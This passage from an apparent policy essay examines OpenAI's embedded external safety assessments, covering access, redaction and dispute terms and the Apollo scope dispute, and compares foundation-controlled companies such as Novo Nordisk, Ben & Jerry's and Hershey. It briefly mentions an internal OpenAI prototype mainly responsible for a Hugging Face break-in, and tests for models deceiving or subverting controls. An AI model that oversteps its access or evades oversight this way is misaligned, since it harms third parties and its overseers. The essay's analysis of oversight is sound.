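- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for success at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
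- Goodfire is to analyse models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.
- Transluce is to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce staff get on-site access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests and records. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security risks.

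OpenAI's rules for the programme also cover "cool off periods", which usually delay a person's move between an assessor and a company it has assessed, so that assessors don't soften a report in the hope of a job at the company.

Under the terms that Transluce and Apollo have described, OpenAI makes the final decision on most questions of access and evidence. In return, the assessors may tell the public when OpenAI refuses a request.

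| Matter | What OpenAI can do | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Models and records | Refuse further access | Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Talking to employees | Decide whom to approve in advance | Apollo can ask to speak to others, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) |
| Using what employees say | Decline to confirm it formally | Apollo can establish the fact another way, or report that OpenAI declined |
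| Confidential evidence | Ask for it to be removed | Both can explain how removals affected their conclusions |
| Results on internal-only models | Keep them out of Transluce's public report | Transluce can give them to the Safety and Security Committee |

Apollo's terms do not allow OpenAI to demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, which may leave readers unable to check it.

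The rule on formal confirmation, which OpenAI calls attestation, has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. Sutskever's 2023 memo, for example, included second-hand claims. But the rule also gives management a say over whether an employee's warning becomes public. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee cannot speak to them in confidence.

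The limit on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Under Transluce's terms, it would have covered the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so an assessor who had found the danger beforehand could not have published results about that model.

The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This may be the most valuable part of the pilot, because the committee has no known staff and will get evidence that managers have not filtered. Neither Transluce nor Apollo has described any power to stop a test, a training run or a release, so it would be up to the committee or the company to act on their findings.

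### A dispute over scope

Critics quickly compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Most employees would have trouble doing their jobs if they could see no messages and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like".

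In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's entire assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to study four questions. One was whether models had tried to subvert controls while OpenAI's staff were using them, which Apollo could not determine from one part of one model's training.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the statement mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. He said OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Both men may be right, if OpenAI meant to begin narrowly and Apollo expected more from the start. In its announcement, OpenAI had promised access to models, training records and monitoring systems for the first stage. This favours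 Apollo's reading, but OpenAI had described the models and training checkpoints as "selected".

Critics now hold OpenAI to the standard set by Anthropic's pledge. The value of that pledge will also depend on whether evaluators can talk to staff without permission, read internal discussions and publish findings about unreleased models.

NPR describes an outside evaluation of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. The evaluation led some people to call for new regulation. It was published on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. This is some evidence that an evaluator can publish on a sensitive subject at a sensitive time, though investors may have welcomed the news that Anthropic's AI was making its researchers faster.

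### Endorsement or information

Critics of these arrangements argue that the company gains an endorsement whatever the evaluators find. It can announce well-regarded partners months before they report. Outside evaluators are especially useful to OpenAI, which, as Faisal explains, resists government-led oversight and offers them as an alternative, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models. An evaluator that accepts weak terms may therefore help delay stronger ones.

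The argument against refusing such work is that refusal usually leaves the public knowing less. Without METR and Redwood, the main account of the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI would have been OpenAI's own. Mowshowitz thinks the embedded programme falls short of Altman's pledge, but he was still glad it existed because nobody had forced OpenAI to admit credible investigators. If the most careful evaluators boycotted the work, it could also be left to less careful ones.

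The reply is persuasive for evaluators who say what they could not examine. Apollo did this after its three days with Astra, and again when it publicly objected to the scope of its pilot. Such statements make it harder for OpenAI to present limited testing as proof of safety. OpenAI can respond by giving Apollo less access next time, but an evaluator that stays quiet to protect its access gives up the main benefit of having it.

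Evaluators have a stronger case for refusing to work under poor conditions when they can refuse together. OpenAI could replace Apollo more easily if Apollo alone walked away than if all the credible groups insisted on the same minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for minimum operating conditions, AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to report the conditions it worked under. So far this is a commitment to disclose conditions, which is weaker than a shared refusal to work below the minimum.

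### Proposed remedies

Several donors or companies could separate evaluators from the companies' money by paying into a common fund whose managers choose the evaluators. METR already receives money from pooled charitable funds. Such a fund could have paid for FrontierMath without giving OpenAI ownership of the problems. It would do less to reduce evaluators' dependence on companies for access. METR, for example, took no money from OpenAI for its work in June but still needed the company's approval to publish.

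Technical measures could reduce the need for trust. *Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of proprietary models, argues that developers want to keep their models secret, while evaluators want to keep their tests secret so that developers can't prepare for them. The paper explores using cryptography and specialised hardware to run tests without either side seeing the other's material. This would have suited FrontierMath better than a verbal promise, but it would not help much with interviewing staff or finding out who ignored a warning.

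The law could require companies to give evaluators access. The same paper notes that the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI included external evaluation among its measures. With a legal requirement, evaluators' access would not depend on a company's goodwill, provided the law also specified what they could see and publish. If it left those details to the company, it would make OpenAI's present arrangement compulsory without making the evaluators more independent.

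Officials could oversee outside evaluations without running the tests themselves, so OpenAI's doubts about the government's expertise do not rule out a government role. Officials could license groups such as METR and Apollo, require companies to open their records to these evaluators, and settle disputes over redactions. Financial auditing is broadly similar. A listed company pays its own auditor, but the law requires the audit and forbids managers to mislead the auditor.

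## Companies outside AI that are controlled by foundations or mission boards

Foundations and trusts controlled ordinary companies long before the first AI laboratories. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* lists Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex among the European examples. Most such owners keep their disagreements private, but open conflicts at the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's and the chocolate maker Hershey give some idea of how much power they have when someone contests it.

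### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has public shareholders, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls most of the votes. In 2025 the company was trying to revive Wegovy's sales under a new chief executive, according to Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*. The board proposed adding a few directors with new skills and keeping its current members, but the Foundation wanted a much bigger change. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two had failed to agree and that shareholders would meet to elect new directors. The board cited the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes" as one reason, in a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

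The shareholders met 24 days later. Seven directors stepped down, including the chair, Helge Lund (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, replaced Lund. Novo Holdings, the Foundation's investment company, said he would serve for a limited period. The only directors who stayed were the head of Novo Holdings and four elected by employees.

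The seven directors left without a fight because the Foundation clearly had enough votes to replace them. But the Foundation wanted to fix a commercial problem, so other investors had little reason to resist and staff had little reason to leave. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that most of the Foundation's aims, such as paying for medical research, depend on dividends from the company. A foundation that replaced the board to keep a profitable drug off the market would have faced much more opposition.

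### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and combined the business with progressive politics. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a separate board. Independent directors who chose their own successors held nine of the board's 11 seats. The board had "primary responsibility" for the mission, directed the company's charitable giving, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged to conflict with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all employees ultimately reported.

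For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private. The board says it once persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory. In May 2021, the board decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. In July, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive had the announcement include a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", against the board's wishes.

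At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever in July, after the transfer closed, and settled that December. It sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking its donations and public statements.

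In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

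The former directors continued the lawsuit and challenged their removal. In March, a charity funded by the brand won permission to join them (Reuters, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, 2026). On 21 August, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The judge also ruled that Magnum should replace Unilever as the main defendant (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, 2026). Meanwhile, Cohen was campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand (Fortune, *They ain't got no soul*, 2026).

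Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses, and they write mainly from the investors' side. The harm to investors is also hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results around then.

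Ben & Jerry's board may have failed because it did not control the staff, the money or the chief executive. It had authority over the mission, but Unilever could act first and argue in court afterwards. The two sides also disagreed about what the mission covered. Fried and Reiter think the board exceeded its authority, because the founding documents emphasised matters such as sustainable farming and required the mission to be "nonpartisan". OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has similar weaknesses, since it depends on the company's staff and nobody has publicly defined "safety and security".

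### Hershey

The trust that supports the Milton Hershey School, a residential school in Pennsylvania, has held a controlling interest in the Hershey chocolate company since 1918. In 2002 it held about a third of the shares and about three-quarters of the votes, according to Education Week (2002). That July the trustees announced that they might sell the controlling stake, because they had a duty to diversify the trust's investments. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company (Fortune, 2016).

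Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to make the trustees show why the sale of Hershey Foods should not need court approval. He was running for governor at the time (PLANSPONSOR, *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale*). He argued that the town of Hershey could suffer a devastating loss of jobs and tax revenue (Levy, *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*). The trustees' lawyer replied that Fisher was exceeding his authority and intruding on the trustees' lawful powers (Fox News, *Trustees contest court order blocking sale of Hershey Foods*).

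In September a judge barred the trust from committing to any sale until he had ruled on Fisher's request. An appeals court upheld the order, and the trustees then settled and voted against selling, as Komoroski recounts. In October the judge lifted the order because no sale was pending any longer. He also required the trust to notify the attorney general promptly in writing if it ever again intended to sell the controlling stake, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

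Fisher stopped the sale by delaying it, without having to prove that it would breach the trust, even though the trustees controlled three-quarters of the votes. He mainly defended the town and its voters, and may not have protected the school's pupils, whom the trust was meant to serve. They might have been better off with a more varied portfolio. In 2016 Hershey shares still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, so a bad decade for the company could have hurt the school badly. California's attorney general had similarly mixed concerns when he negotiated with OpenAI, and his conditions included keeping its headquarters in the state.

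### Research on foundation-owned companies

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has led much of the research on foundation-owned companies, which are unusually common in Denmark. In 2018 he and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies there changed owners and managers less often, carried less debt and survived longer than other Danish companies. Low debt helps a company withstand a bad year. Earlier studies had generally found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others, which was surprising because nobody at a foundation gets rich when the company does well.

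Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, later studied more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies. These tended to perform better financially when the foundation kept more distance from the company, for example by having fewer people serve on both boards. The study did not measure safety, but its finding raises doubts about OpenAI's structure, because the foundation and company boards overlap.

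These comparisons do not show that foundation ownership made the companies last longer. Founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already strong, since a failing one cannot pay for much charity. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies are strong, with an 80% chance of lasting 40 years, and 50 are weak, with a 20% chance. Founders give 20 of the strong ones to foundations, and the change of owner has no effect on survival. About 16 of those 20 companies survive, or 80%, compared with about 34 of the other 80, or 42.5%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find the foundation-owned companies nearly twice as likely to survive.

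Researchers can adjust for a company's size, age and industry more easily than for what the founder knew about its prospects. Takeovers also complicate the comparison. A company that accepts a good offer may disappear from the records as a separate business even if its factories and products do well. A foundation with most of the votes can refuse every offer, so its company may survive longer without being better run.

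Profits and survival, however well measured, are weak evidence of whether a public mission is protected. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls to fund its charitable work from those it controls to make the business itself follow the mission. Novo Nordisk and Hershey belong to the first group, so their profits are good evidence that the arrangement is working. OpenAI is supposed to belong to the second, and it could earn enormous profits while its Foundation neglected safety entirely.

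A better test would examine cases where a company had to choose between its mission and its profits. Very few companies could be included. Fried and Reiter know of only three that have raised money from investors while letting self-appointed people override those investors for a purpose sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Foundations and trusts also control the engineering company Bosch and the clothing company Patagonia, but neither has outside investors.

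### Does the need for profit wear down the mission?

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued soon after Altman's dismissal that AI developers need so much money that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". He and Lucian Bebchuk had earlier argued similarly that directors of ordinary companies have strong reasons to favour shareholders, because shareholders elect them and the directors' pay often depends on the share price. A nonprofit parent can remove these incentives at the top, but investors who pay in instalments can still withhold the next one, and employees with shares can threaten to leave.

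Investors' behaviour at OpenAI supports Tallarita's argument. The for-profit company created in 2019 warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that the mission took precedence over profit. Thrive Capital and other investors had agreed to put the mission first, but when the board's decision to remove Altman in 2023 threatened their investment, they used their influence to campaign for his return.

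Anthropic's investors had already negotiated some protection. Fried and Reiter found that under the certificate in force in spring 2026, some board decisions could require the vote of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of all directors. The Trust's four appointees made up only 57% of a seven-member board. A private agreement listed these decisions, so outsiders could not tell how much control the Trust's majority gave it.

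According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), Tallarita concludes that corporate governance can help during a transition but cannot replace government regulation of catastrophic risks in the long run. He also doubts that attorneys general have the time and staff to police nonprofits well. Jones, in *Enterprise Foundations*, is somewhat more hopeful and thinks attorneys general, and perhaps the federal tax authority, could in theory force OpenAI's nonprofit to put public benefit ahead of profit. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident shows that an attorney general may be willing to confront OpenAI, though the state sued only after the damage had occurred.

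Fried and Reiter worry more that mission guardians will do too much. Nobody can replace the guardians if they misjudge the mission, and they have no financial incentive to pursue it. Fried and Reiter think both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in 2023 fit this pattern. They predict that few companies will choose such guardians unless investors can remove them, but two failures are a small sample. They also accept that OpenAI's present directors may be tempted to put profit or growth ahead of the mission, which is much closer to Tallarita's concern.

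The best reply to Tallarita builds on Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025). They observe that nonprofits run successful businesses in many industries without shareholders to keep managers in line, and argue that a shared purpose can do this instead. On this view, people who joined a company to make AI safe will object when managers neglect safety, and a company that ignores them will find it harder to recruit others like them, so managers face pressures besides profit.

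A defender of these structures can add that companies can sometimes raise capital without giving up control, because investors who want the shares badly enough will accept weak rights. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock market listing (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)), although the Trust elects most of the board and the founders control the general vote.

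This is a good answer to the claim that profit must always override a company's mission, but Anthropic's listing does not yet prove that the company will keep to its mission. Investors accepted those terms while the company was growing fast. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Eldar and Ørberg also object that accounts like Hwang and Lund's oversimplify, because many nonprofits own companies mainly for the income (*Is It Really About Purpose?*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

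Eldar and Ørberg propose that the law should require nonprofits to be independent of investors with a financial interest in the company, and put less emphasis on independence from donors or founders. Anthropic's rule that trustees may not own its shares fits this proposal. The proposal is harder to apply to OpenAI, because its Foundation is one of the company's largest investors.

### What carries over to AI companies

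Novo Nordisk is a useful precedent for the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. A determined foundation can replace most of a large company's board within weeks, and directors who expect to lose may leave quietly. Hershey is relevant to OpenAI but much less so to Anthropic, whose Trust is not a charity supervised by an attorney general. Ben & Jerry's is a warning for both, because owners who control the staff and the money can bypass a board that has authority over only part of the business, and may also be able to rewrite its membership rules.

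AI developers differ from these companies mainly in their need for outside capital. Hershey and Novo Nordisk earn enough from their products to pay their owners, while the leading AI developers have had to raise tens of billions of dollars for computers. Anthropic's cash gives it some freedom for now. But a trust that stops an AI company from selling its best model may also make it harder for the company to raise more money, whereas the Hershey trustees could turn down a $12.5 billion offer and still collect dividends.

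AI researchers who resign can also take much of their value to a competitor, whereas a Hershey worker cannot take the brand or the factory. Competitors may also pick up whatever a cautious developer abandons. When a chocolate company drops a product for ethical reasons, the public gets most of the benefit even if a rival copies the product. But if one AI developer delays a dangerous model and another releases something similar a month later, the delay may have postponed the risk by only a month.

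AI companies have one legal advantage over Hershey and most older companies. As public benefit corporations, they can more easily refuse a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the buyer's likely conduct against the price.

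Courts will find it harder to intervene in time at an AI developer than at Hershey. Selling Hershey required bids, negotiations and a public announcement, which gave Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, several weeks to go to court. A developer can release a model in a day, and outsiders may not know beforehand that anyone inside objected. California's right to 21 days' notice from OpenAI does not cover the release of a model.
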